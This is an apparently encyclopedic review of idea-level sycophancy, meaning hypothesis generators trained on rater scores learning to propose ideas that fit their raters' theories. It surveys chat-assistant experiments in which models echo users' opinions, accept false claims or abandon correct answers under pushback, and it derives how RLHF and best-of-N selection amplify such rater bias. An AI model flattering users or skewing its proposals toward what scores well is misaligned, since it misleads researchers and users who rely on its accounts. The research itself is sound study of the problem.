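# Idea-level sycophancy in hypothesis generators trained on rater approval

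## What the claim says and how generators come to be trained on approval

A hypothesis generator is a language model, or a system built on one, that proposes research ideas or scientific hypotheses. Developers increasingly train these generators on scores that experts or other models give to their proposals. This training might produce idea-level sycophancy, in which the generator learns to propose hypotheses that fit its raters' existing beliefs more often than the evidence warrants, because those hypotheses score well. Chat assistants have a similar problem, having learned from human feedback to agree with their users' opinions.

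### A field with two theories

The neuroscience of consciousness shows how this could happen. Two of its leading theories associate consciousness with different parts of the brain. Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a network of neurons' ability to influence itself, and its proponents place that network mainly at the back of the cortex. In global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), something becomes conscious when the brain amplifies it and broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a central role. Suppose someone looks at a picture for a second and a half. IIT predicts activity at the back of the brain for as long as the experience lasts. GNWT predicts a short burst in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appears and another when it vanishes, with little in between.

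*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested these predictions on 256 people, using pass and fail criteria that proponents of both theories had helped set in advance. The results challenged both theories. The back of the cortex lacked the sustained synchronisation that IIT requires, and the second prefrontal burst that GNWT predicts was mostly missing. The organisers declined to name a winner, and a well-informed scientist can still hold either view. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, GNWT's proponents have since published their own reading of the data.

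Suppose a laboratory trains a hypothesis generator for this field and happens to recruit only adherents of IIT to score its output. Nobody asks them to favour IIT, and they score each idea for plausibility and importance as honestly as they can. The generator produces two explanations of why anaesthetics abolish awareness. One is that the drug breaks up connections within the back of the cortex, and the other is that it stops the prefrontal cortex from broadcasting. These raters will tend to find the first more plausible. After thousands of such judgements, the generator would learn to put the back of the cortex into its explanations and to drop experiments that could count against IIT. If adherents of GNWT had scored the same candidates, it would have learned to favour prefrontal broadcasting and to drop experiments that could count against GNWT.

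A generator trained on approval could also learn which methods its raters prefer. Ferrante and colleagues observe that support for a theory of consciousness often depends heavily on how researchers chose to study it, which they take as a sign of confirmation bias. A generator that learned to propose its raters' favourite experimental designs would therefore also favour some of the results those designs tend to give.

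### From candidate ideas to a trained generator

Training begins when a language model receives a research question, often with a summary of the literature, and writes several proposals. A rater, either a person or another model, then scores each proposal or picks the better of two. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, prefer pairwise choices because there is no objective, universal scale for scoring a single idea, and comparing two is easier.

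Training consumes far more proposals than people can read, so developers build a reward model: a second model that learns from the ratings to predict how much raters will like an output. A standard recipe for pairwise choices, the Bradley–Terry model, gives every idea a number r and sets

P(rater prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

A one-point lead then means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the numbers until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The record doesn't include the reasons for those choices, so if the IIT adherents mostly chose explanations that involve the back of the cortex, that feature will raise an idea's predicted reward just as clarity or feasibility does.

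Developers can use the finished reward model in two ways. In best-of-N selection, they leave the generator unchanged, draw N candidates and keep the one with the highest predicted reward. In reinforcement learning, they change the generator. In a common version, the generator writes a group of ideas for one request, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the text of the above-average ideas more probable and that of the below-average ideas less probable. A penalty usually limits how far the generator drifts from its starting point. After reinforcement learning, the generator's parameters encode the raters' preferences, which therefore affect its proposals even when no reward model is running. Optimisation pressure is how strongly either method pushes towards high reward. It increases with a larger N, longer training or a weaker penalty.

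*Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) surveys several systems that depart from this chain. Direct preference optimisation trains the generator on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model, though according to the survey it often favours safe answers over variety. CycleResearcher, which drafts whole papers, takes its reward from a model trained on peer reviews. The reviewers wrote those reviews to judge papers, and may not know that their judgements now influence what a machine proposes.

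Ratings are needed because reinforcement learning requires thousands of rewards quickly, and experiments are too slow to provide them. In mathematics and programming, a reward can come from a known answer or a test that the code must pass. Tong and colleagues point out that this approach is hard to apply to idea generation, which has no such answer to check against. An experiment can in principle check a hypothesis, but the consciousness study took 42 scientists seven years (The New York Times, 2025) and left the main question open.

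Raters judge ideas before the proposed experiments have produced any results. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is true across the field. The ratings may predict those results poorly. The survey describes a benchmark built on seven machine-learning research competitions, in which ratings of a method's novelty had a correlation of −0.06 with its measured performance. The ratings may have been good judgements of novelty, but using them as a reward would have done almost nothing to favour methods that worked.

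### The definition and its two forms

A rater's commitments are the theories, methods and assumptions that the rater already accepts, including those of a school of thought. A congruent hypothesis is one that fits a rater's commitments, whether or not it is true. Idea-level sycophancy is a generator's tendency to propose congruent hypotheses more often than the evidence warrants because raters reward them.

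The definition requires that the ratings caused the generator's unwarranted lean toward its raters' commitments. Agreement with those commitments can be warranted. If IIT is right, for example, a good generator should often point to the back of the cortex. A generator can also absorb an unwarranted lean from the scientific literature before any rater sees its work, and the definition excludes that case. *SWAY* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models, treats ordinary sycophancy in a similar causal way: the same model, given the same content, would have answered differently if the user had taken a different stance. The corresponding claim for ideas is that the same generator, given the same literature and requests, would have proposed different hypotheses if its raters had held different commitments.

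The phrase "beyond what the evidence warrants" is harder to define, because it requires a baseline. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes one proposal for chat assistants, which is to measure how much further a model moves towards a user's position than a perfectly rational reasoner would on the same evidence. The paper adds that somebody must still decide what the rational reasoner would conclude. In consciousness research, nobody knows what share of good hypotheses should involve the back of the cortex.

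The fault could take two forms. In the pool-wide form, the generator learns commitments that most of its raters share, and its ideas reflect them for every user. A GNWT adherent who used the imagined IIT-trained generator would get IIT-flavoured ideas too. This form is harder to notice because all users see the same lean. "Sycophancy" is a slightly odd word for it, since the raters whose approval shaped the ideas are absent and the user may not share their views.

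In the rater-specific form, the proposals depend on which rater's scores trained the generator, or on who seems likely to judge the result. Developers might train a separate generator for each researcher, as Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) do in *TIGER*. A single generator might also pick up cues from a user's publication list or vocabulary. A generator is matched to a rater if it was trained on that rater's ratings, and off-target if it was trained on someone else's.

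Scientists do seem to have preferences that could produce both forms. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,749 scientists for *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* and found that they preferred machine-generated ideas that resembled their own. Pool-wide sycophancy would probably narrow what a whole field considers, while the rater-specific kind would give each school hypotheses that agree with its existing views. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026), a simulation study, mentions that personalisation could strengthen confirmation bias in individuals and increase polarisation between groups.

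Some tailoring is legitimate, as when a researcher asks for ideas within IIT and gets them. It becomes a problem when the researcher asks an open question and the generator returns only ideas that fit the researcher's views, presenting them as the best available.

### How it differs from agreeing with a user

Opinion sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a view that the user has stated or implied, even when it is wrong. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy and found that the early empirical work defined it as agreement with a position the user had stated. But a request to a hypothesis generator may contain no opinion. For example, "Suggest how anaesthetics abolish awareness" is neutral between the theories, so any lean in the reply would come from training. An evaluation that inserts an opinion into the prompt and checks whether the reply shifts could therefore miss the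 pool-wide form completely.

Studies of opinion sycophancy can also often rely on a known right answer. In 44 of the 70 papers, the behaviour under study included a model contradicting a correct answer to agree with a user's error. A new hypothesis usually has no known answer to contradict, which is why it needs testing and why an evaluator cannot simply count mistakes.

A reader can point to the sentence in which an opinion-sycophantic assistant agrees with something false, but a generator's bias may show only in its whole set of proposals. It could offer ten hypotheses that are each reasonable but all congruent, and omit an incongruent eleventh. A reader would notice the omission only by comparing the set with what it might have contained. The nearest category in Ye and colleagues' taxonomy, in which they placed 16 papers, covers framing, hedging, selective evidence and omitted alternatives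 that favour a user's leaning without endorsing it.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment that comes closer still. It uses the 2-4-6 task, in which a person tries to work out a hidden rule about triples of numbers from examples. Chat models in their default state tended to supply examples that confirmed the user's guess. The bias was in what the models offered, as it would be in idea-level sycophancy, but here the user had stated a guess and the task had a known answer.

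### Persuasive wording and popular topics

Two other faults can raise a generator's scores without involving anyone's commitments. One is persuasive wording, since a generator can learn to sound confident, promise large effects or describe a modest study in grand terms. Rewriting the proposal in plain prose should remove that advantage, and Gu and colleagues include this step in their training. A congruent hypothesis would keep its advantage after the rewrite, because the rater likes what it asserts.

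The other is a preference for popular topics. A generator rewarded for expected citations, like the one Tong and colleagues trained, might drift towards subjects that many people already study. Anaesthesia could be one, but its popularity does not determine whether a hypothesis about it favours IIT or GNWT. The two faults are hard to separate where one theory dominates a field, because the popular topics are then largely the ones that theory has made interesting.

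### Paradigms and plausibility

One rater's commitments may be a personal quirk. Those of a scientific school are more systematic, and the usual word for them is "paradigm". Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, gave the term its modern sense in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm in Kuhn's sense is an achievement that later researchers take as their model, together with the theories, methods and standards that a community adopts along with it. Most research solves puzzles within the paradigm and leaves the paradigm itself alone. Adherents of rival paradigms may disagree about which problems matter and even about what would count as solving them. (IIT and GNWT are a mild case, given that their proponents managed to agree on a joint experiment.)

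A paradigm affects how plausible a new hypothesis seems because people judge it against what they already accept. Suppose a hypothesis has a 60% chance of being true if theory T is right and a 10% chance if T is wrong. A rater who is 90% confident in T should give the hypothesis a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 55%. A rater who is 20% confident in T should give it 20%. Both have reasoned correctly from their confidence in T, but reward models trained on their separate ratings would learn to score the hypothesis differently. Motivation may widen the gap. "We are not incentivized to kill our own ideas," Lucia Melloni, one of the scientists behind the consciousness study, told The New York Times.

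Machine raters can also adopt a paradigm, at least when instructed to. In *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2025) had ChatGPT score 1,490 sociology articles from eight pairs of competing paradigms. When the prompt told it to follow one paradigm and oppose the other, it gave articles from the opposed side lower scores, in some cases substantially. It favoured its own side only slightly. A second study, of 3,940 articles, described the paradigms without naming them and found a similar penalty for many of them, though not all. ChatGPT's written reports never seemed to give the paradigm as the reason for a low score, so a developer reading them would have had little warning of the bias. Both studies used ratings of existing articles, made under instruction, so they don't show whether a generator trained on such ratings would change what it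 proposes.

### An inference without a direct test

The claim as a whole is inferred from experiments on chat assistants, studies of peer review, expert ratings of machine-generated ideas and a few attempts to train generators on such ratings. Most of this work addressed other questions. No direct test appears to have been published by December 2026. Such a test would train otherwise identical generators on ratings from rival schools of thought and compare the theories behind the hypotheses they then proposed. Gu and colleagues come closest. They found that model raters preferred ideas from the generators matched to them over ideas from off-target generators, but they did not sort the ideas by theory or examine whether the evidence favoured them.

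## Experiments on chat assistants that agree with their users

Researchers have measured opinion sycophancy in language models since at least 2022. Their experiments are the main reason to suspect that hypothesis generators could develop a similar fault. They also give some reason to doubt this, because the link between human ratings and sycophancy is weaker than it first seemed.

### Biographies and matching answers

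*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) gave language models a short biography of an invented user, followed by a question with two possible answers. The questions covered politics, philosophy and natural language processing research. In one of the research questions, the user is a language researcher who thinks recent progress on text generation has been remarkable, and the model has to say whether most of that research is on the wrong track. Experts disagree about these questions, so the score was how often the model's answer matched the user's view. A model that ignored the biography would match about half the time.

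Models matched their users' opinions more often as they grew, up to the largest in the study, which had 52 billion parameters. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, found the same trend in Google's PaLM models. The rate rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. When the prompts left out the users' opinions, the models did not favour the answers those users would have liked. Some models rejected false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 when asked directly, but tended to accept them when a user introduced as a professor of mathematics agreed with the sums.

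These results are mostly relevant to the rater-specific form of sycophancy in hypothesis generators. A generator that reads a researcher's biography could tailor its proposals in the same way. One way to check would be to swap the biography while keeping the request fixed. But the models in these experiments chose between two prewritten answers and did not have to come up with their own.

Wei and colleagues also found a partial remedy that might be hard to apply to hypotheses. They trained models on true and false claims paired with random user opinions, so that the opinions did not predict the answers. Afterwards the models matched users' views 4.7% to 10.0% less often, even on questions with no correct answer. However, the training worked reliably only after the researchers removed claims that the model could not already judge. Nobody can yet judge most new hypotheses, so developers would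 have to train on settled science and hope that the effect carried over to new hypotheses.

### What raters rewarded

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic tasks. The assistants gave an argument more positive feedback when the user claimed to like it, and they repeated users' mistakes about who had written a poem. A tentative wrong suggestion from the user cut accuracy by up to 27%. When users replied to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

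Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause of the sycophancy in the ratings. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model given only these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a full reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and the raters also favored truthful replies.

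The next experiment tested how optimising against the reward model used to train Claude 2 affected sycophancy. Best-of-N selection with up to 32 candidates reduced both wrong answers that followed the user's suggestion and repetition of the user's mistakes about poems. Reinforcement learning increased both this repetition and biased feedback. Sharma and colleagues also built a less sycophantic reward model by adding a request for truthful answers to the text it scored. Best-of-N selection consistently gave more sycophantic replies with the ordinary reward model than with the modified one.

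The same could happen with ideas. Raters who favour congruent hypotheses may also favour clear, careful and original ones, and those other preferences could have more influence on the generator during training. A bias in the ratings is therefore not enough to show that training will make the generator propose more congruent hypotheses.

Sharma and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to choose between a reply that corrected a misconception and a persuasive reply that endorsed it. Although these raters were not the users who held the misconception, they sometimes chose the false reply, more often when the misconception was harder to spot. The Claude 2 reward model scored the false reply higher 45% of the time on the hardest cases. This looks more like raters being misled by persuasive wording than raters rewarding agreement with their own views. Experts rating hypotheses might be harder to mislead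 about facts, but they would hold stronger views of their own.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded replies in three preference datasets, separating cases where the user was right from cases where the user needed correcting. In the Anthropic dataset, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values. When users made invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured disagreement.

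Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that raters can have good reasons to reward agreement, yet a model trained on their ratings can still learn to agree in general. This seems a particular risk for hypotheses. If a field's main theory is mostly right, its adherents will be right to give high scores to many ideas that fit it, and a generator could learn to produce such ideas even where the theory is weak. The differences between datasets are more encouraging, since they suggest that the choice of raters and instructions matters a good deal.

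A model rater's scoring instructions can introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model using scoring instructions that either emphasised or played down each value. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points, while values picked at random raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. An instruction to reward hypotheses for "consistency with established theory" might have a comparable effect on a generator, but the experiment did not include scientific criteria.

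### Where in training the habit begins

Idea-level sycophancy comes from ratings by definition, but researchers disagree about how much opinion sycophancy does. Perez and colleagues found opinion sycophancy in models with no training on human feedback. Wei and colleagues later wrote that adding this training did not reduce it and sometimes increased it, while Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, wrote that it did not change.

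Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models at each stage of their training. After supervised fine-tuning, an early stage in which a model learns to imitate example responses, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Human approval might still have contributed indirectly, because other models trained on preferences had written many of the example responses.

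*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training. Yang and colleagues, who also studied this model, saw that stage add only 2 to 4 points on their three tests. Most of the larger increase came from pairs in which one model supplied the preferred answer and another the rejected one. The trained model's sycophancy depended on how sycophantic the model supplying the preferred answers was relative to the one supplying the rejected answers.

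Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as sycophancy. Yao and colleagues measured two behaviours in 13 open models: deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", and giving up a correct answer when the user objected without offering a reason. Every base model (one with only its initial training on text) deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable stranger's. The base models mostly kept their correct answers when the user objected, but every model with further training gave them up more often, and this increase had begun by supervised fine-tuning. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes more of the sycophancy to reward models and gives a mathematical account of how optimisation magnifies their bias.

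A study of idea-level sycophancy would therefore need to examine the generator before it is trained on any ratings. Otherwise, deference learned from ordinary text could be mistaken for an effect of the raters. The OLMo result suggests also checking where the preferred and rejected ideas came from. If developers always take preferred ideas from one strong model and rejected ideas from a weak one, the generator might inherit the strong model's theoretical leanings. This would look like the pool-wide form even though no rater's commitments had caused it.

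### Framing, omission and inferred views

All these experiments looked mainly for open agreement. Ye and colleagues' taxonomy has a separate category for framing and omission. They also surveyed 106 experts on sycophancy and related subjects, who broadly agreed that favouring a user's position through selective framing counts as sycophancy, as does endorsing it outright. Tests of one behaviour may reveal little about another. Ye and colleagues note that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark based on factual pushback, but the least on one based on personal advice.

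They also describe an experiment by Rathje and colleagues (2025) that separated warm, validating language from one-sided facts. The warm language mostly made people enjoy the conversation and think well of the chatbot, while the one-sided facts mostly made their attitudes more extreme. A list of hypotheses that all favour one theory resembles the one-sided facts, and it would still be one-sided if the flattery were removed.

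In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues, mostly at MIT, tested whether models mirror views that a user did not state in the request. They had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked two models to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes. Each student compared answers written with and without access to that student's conversations, and rated on a four-point scale how closely each answer reflected their political views.

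Access to the conversations made no significant difference on average, but it did matter when the model could infer the student's politics. To check this, the researchers asked the model to describe the student's politics and the student to grade the description. Answers based on a very accurate understanding scored a quarter to half a point higher than answers from a model that could infer nothing. The descriptions were at least somewhat accurate for 45% of students with Claude Sonnet 4 and 71% with GPT 4.1 Mini.

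This is probably the chat experiment closest to hypothesis generation, because the request contained no opinion and the model had to choose what to propose. A scientist's conversations about work might reveal theoretical commitments more readily than a student's everyday queries reveal politics. But the study involved few people and two models, and it did not assess whether the proposed policies were good. The models had not trained on the students' ratings, so any tailoring came from the conversation history.

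Open agreement followed a different pattern. Given a profile condensed from the students' conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro became 45% more likely to tell people they had done nothing wrong when others had judged them at fault. Unrelated conversations raised Llama 4 Scout's rate by 15%. Neither the students' conversations nor their profiles changed GPT 5.1's rate significantly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly found that a conversation with a different person could increase inappropriate agreement. A hypothesis generator could therefore become more agreeable after a long conversation without having identified its user's commitments.

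### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths use the 2-4-6 rule-guessing task to explain why a biased selection of true examples can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly.

Suppose a person has seen 2-4-6 and thinks two rules are equally likely. The broad rule, which is the true one, allows any three even numbers. The narrow rule requires even numbers that go up by two. Suppose one in ten triples drawn under the broad rule goes up by two. An unbiased helper draws the next example from the true rule, and nine times out of ten this example will rule out the narrow rule.

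A sycophantic helper asks for the person's guess and draws an example from the triples that fit it. If the guess is the narrow rule, the example might be 8-10-12. This triple is ten times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one, so a person who takes it for an independent sample should raise their confidence in the narrow rule from 50% to 91%. A second such example raises it to 99%. The person updates correctly but wrongly assumes that the examples are independent of their guess.

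Now imagine a large group in the same position, half of whom guess each rule. After one example, those who guessed the broad rule have an average confidence of 91% in it, and those who guessed the narrow rule have 9%. The group's average confidence in the truth is still 50%. With an unbiased helper it would have risen to 91%. Batista and Griffiths prove the general result. If d₀ is the evidence a person starts with, d₁ the helper's example and h any rule, then

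average of P(h | d₀, d₁) = P(h | d₀),

where the average covers all the guesses people might make and all the examples they would then receive. Individuals become surer of whatever they guessed, but the group gets no closer to the truth.

To test this, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people to play three rounds with a GPT-5.1 chatbot. The hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions and counted how many people found the rule.

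| How the chatbot behaved | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Gave examples that contradicted the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the person, with no instructions about examples | 11.8% |
| Gave examples that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% |

The default chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by 5.4 points with the default chatbot and 9.5 with the confirming one, but fell by 56.8 with random examples. The difference in discovery between the default and random groups is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the difference between the confirming and contradicting groups could be.

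Each triple in this game is evidence, but a hypothesis is only a proposal, so a researcher who receives ten congruent hypotheses has no new data and should not become more confident, unless they mistake the generator for an independent expert. The mechanism becomes more relevant when a generator also proposes experiments. Real experiments can fail to support a theory, but even accurate evidence can mislead. The chatbot's examples all obeyed the true rule, and they misled people because they also fit the narrow rule. A generator could do similar harm by favouring experiments whose expected results fit its raters' theory and rival theories equally well.

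### When the request contains no view

These studies measured how much a model agreed with someone whose view it had access to. Perez and colleagues put the view in a biography, Batista and Griffiths had the player type it in, and the students in the MIT study had left clues to their views in two weeks of conversation. The studies did not measure sycophancy in a generator that receives a neutral request when its raters are absent.

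The size of the effect is also hard to extrapolate to hypothesis generators. The crowdworkers in the Anthropic dataset chose replies as if they had written the requests themselves, so they could read the user's belief while judging. An expert comparing two hypotheses has beliefs that the text doesn't state. Those beliefs could influence the choice more than a stranger's stated opinion does, because the expert holds them, or less, because experts may try to judge fairly.

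## The formal argument from biased ratings to biased proposals

If experts' beliefs bias their ratings even slightly, training can bias the generator's proposals considerably more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia, gives the fullest account of how this works. It analyses how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make chat assistants more likely to agree with mistaken users. Most of the mathematics also applies to hypothesis generators, though the paper does not make that extension.

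Economists studied a human version of this problem much earlier. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisors' opinions when a firm relies on subjective performance evaluations. The incentive arises from the firm's need to motivate effort, and the firm may do better to give up incentive contracts so that workers stay honest. Unlike these workers, a language model can learn to conform without having a motive or representing what its raters believe, because training makes high-scoring text more common.

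### How optimisation magnifies a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia describe training as a trade-off between earning a high reward and staying close to the base model, which here means the model before this training. For a given request, the best possible trade-off gives each response y the probability

π(y) = π_base(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z.

Here π_base(y) is the base model's probability of writing y, and r(y) is the reward. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. β represents optimisation pressure, and at β = 0 the trained model is identical to the base model. If one response scores a point higher than another, training at β = 1 multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 2.7, and training at β = 4 multiplies it by about 55.

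Now take any feature that a response either has or lacks, and let g be 1 for responses that have it and 0 for the others. The change in how often the feature appears is

change = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

with the covariance taken over the base model's responses. The feature becomes more common exactly when responses that have it also have a higher average value of e^(βr). Why they score higher makes no difference.

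Under weak pressure the change is roughly β × p × (1 − p) × Δ. Here p is the share of base responses with the feature, and Δ, the mean reward gap, is the average reward of responses with the feature minus the average reward of those without it. The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero when the base model almost always or almost never produces the feature, so weak pressure then has little effect on how often the feature appears.

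Best-of-N selection has a similar formula:

change = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of base responses that score no higher than the one in question. This formula depends only on how responses rank, so doubling every reward would change nothing. It also describes the selection exactly, whereas the formula for reinforcement learning assumes perfect optimisation.

### How ratings produce the gap

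Optimisation can magnify a reward gap but cannot create one, so the gap has to come from the ratings. It can arise only from comparisons between a response with the feature and one without it, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia call mixed pairs. Their measure of bias is the average over all mixed pairs of the log-odds ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that raters prefer the response with the feature. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters' choices correctly and there is enough data, this average equals the mean reward gap. Raters who prefer the response with the feature 62% of the time in every mixed pair therefore produce a mean gap of about 0.5.

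A high win rate does not guarantee a positive gap in average reward. Suppose nine in ten responses with the feature beat their rivals 65% of the time, and the tenth wins only once in a thousand comparisons. Responses with the feature still win about 59% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is 0.13 lower because the few terrible responses outweigh the many narrow wins. The sign of the gap can also be wrong when the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters badly, unless the bias is large compared with the error.

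The paper offers two explanations for why raters might favour agreement with a mistaken user. Raters may prefer the reply that seems more supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may share the belief and choose the reply that matches it, which the paper calls self-agreement. If self-agreement is a major cause, the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the replies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia leave this as a conjecture.

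### What the measurements found

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding users' mistakes to factual quiz questions. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and tentatively suggests that it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to agree and 64 when told to correct the mistake. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons, then scored the replies.

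Agreeing replies had a higher average reward than corrective ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar across the reward models, even though the largest had about 17 times as many parameters as the smallest.

To test whether the sign of the gap predicts the effect of optimisation, the researchers then ran best-of-N selection on a different model's replies. As N grew, the selected replies became more sycophantic where the gap favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues found that optimisation increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning, though this was a single comparison.

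The sign test is good evidence for the mechanism. The 30–40% figure is less certain, because the two sets of instructions may have changed the tone of the replies as well as their content. The researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment, so some of the gap could reflect a preference for encouraging prose.

### Replacing the user with the rater

The covariance formula holds for any feature of a response, so g can mark hypotheses that are congruent with the rater instead of replies that agree with the user. Under the paper's assumptions about training, the formula then implies that if congruent hypotheses earn higher rewards, training will make them more common.

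The quiz experiments do not settle the empirical question of whether congruent hypotheses earn higher rewards. Self-agreement is the more relevant of the paper's two explanations, because a neutral request contains no user opinion for a rater to support. The conjecture about prompt writers has a counterpart in researchers who request ideas for their own projects and then rate them. Their commitments could influence both how they frame the question and how they score the ideas. Using independent raters would separate the framing from the scoring, but those raters would still have commitments of their own.

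A balanced dataset may also do more to reduce sycophancy toward raters than sycophancy toward users. In a chat, the prompt reveals the user's view, so when raters reward agreement with users on both sides of a debate, the reward model can learn to favor agreement in general. A neutral request for hypotheses reveals no view, so a reward model without information about the rater can only learn which theory raters tend to prefer. If raters from two schools rate equally often, their preferences may cancel.

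### A worked example

Suppose half of a base generator's proposals fit the commitments of one school of thought, and all the raters belong to that school. The two kinds of proposal are otherwise equally good, but the reward model scores the ones that fit 0.5 higher. This is a mild preference, equivalent to choosing the proposal that fits in 62% of pairs with one of each kind.

The tilt multiplies the odds of a congruent proposal by e^(0.5β). At β = 1, the odds rise from 1 to 1.65 and the congruent share becomes 62%, which matches the rate at which the raters prefer congruent ideas. At β = 4, the odds are 7.4 and the share is 88%. The raters would still choose the other school's idea in 38% of mixed pairs, but the generator now proposes such an idea only 12% of the time.

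If developers train four times at β = 1, each time limiting the drift only from the latest version, the exponents add and the result is the same 88%. Raters might also mistake the generator's proposals for independent evidence, an error that *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes. They could then become more committed to their theory and favour it more strongly in the next round, which would widen the gap.

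Now suppose 70% of the raters belong to this school and 30% to a rival school with an equally strong opposite preference. A random rater prefers the first school's idea with probability 0.7 × 0.622 + 0.3 × 0.378, or about 55%. A reward model trained without data on who made each choice fits a gap of ln(0.549 / 0.451), or about 0.20. The table gives the first school's share of the proposals.

| Raters | Fitted gap | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 4 |
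|---|---|---|---|
| All from one school | 0.50 | 62% | 88% |
| Split 70/30 | 0.20 | 55% | 69% |
| Split 50/50 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

A mixed panel helps a good deal at these settings, but it does not protect completely. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) considers the extreme case in which nothing limits the drift from the base model. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, the model that maximises reward always gives the majority's answer. The paper proposes instead to match the model's output probabilities to the reward model's learned preferences. In the 70/30 example, this would give the larger school 55% of the proposals.

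The way reward models combine disagreeing raters can also hide strong minority opinions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a standard reward model implicitly ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that rewards an option for how often it beats the others. Suppose the 70% majority privately rate their school's ideas 2 points higher than the alternatives, while the 30% minority rate them 6 points lower. On average, raters put the majority's ideas 0.4 points below the alternatives. But those ideas win 62% of comparisons, so the reward model scores them higher. If the minority feel strongly because they know of a fatal flaw, the reward model gives that knowledge little weight.

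An even split removes the pool-wide form from this example, but it can leave the rater-specific form. If the reward model and the generator can both recognise a rater's school, perhaps from a publication list, the two schools' preferences no longer cancel. At β = 4, 88% of the proposals each school receives would then be congruent, but the proposals would look balanced when averaged over all users.

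### Variation in quality

Real proposals also differ in other qualities that raters care about, which dilutes the effect of the raters' commitments. This matters most for best-of-N selection. If only congruence affected the reward, the method would return an incongruent idea only when every candidate was incongruent. With four candidates, this would happen 6% of the time, even if the reward gap were tiny. If rewards within each group instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the gap between the groups is still 0.5, best-of-16 selection returns a congruent idea about 71% of the time.

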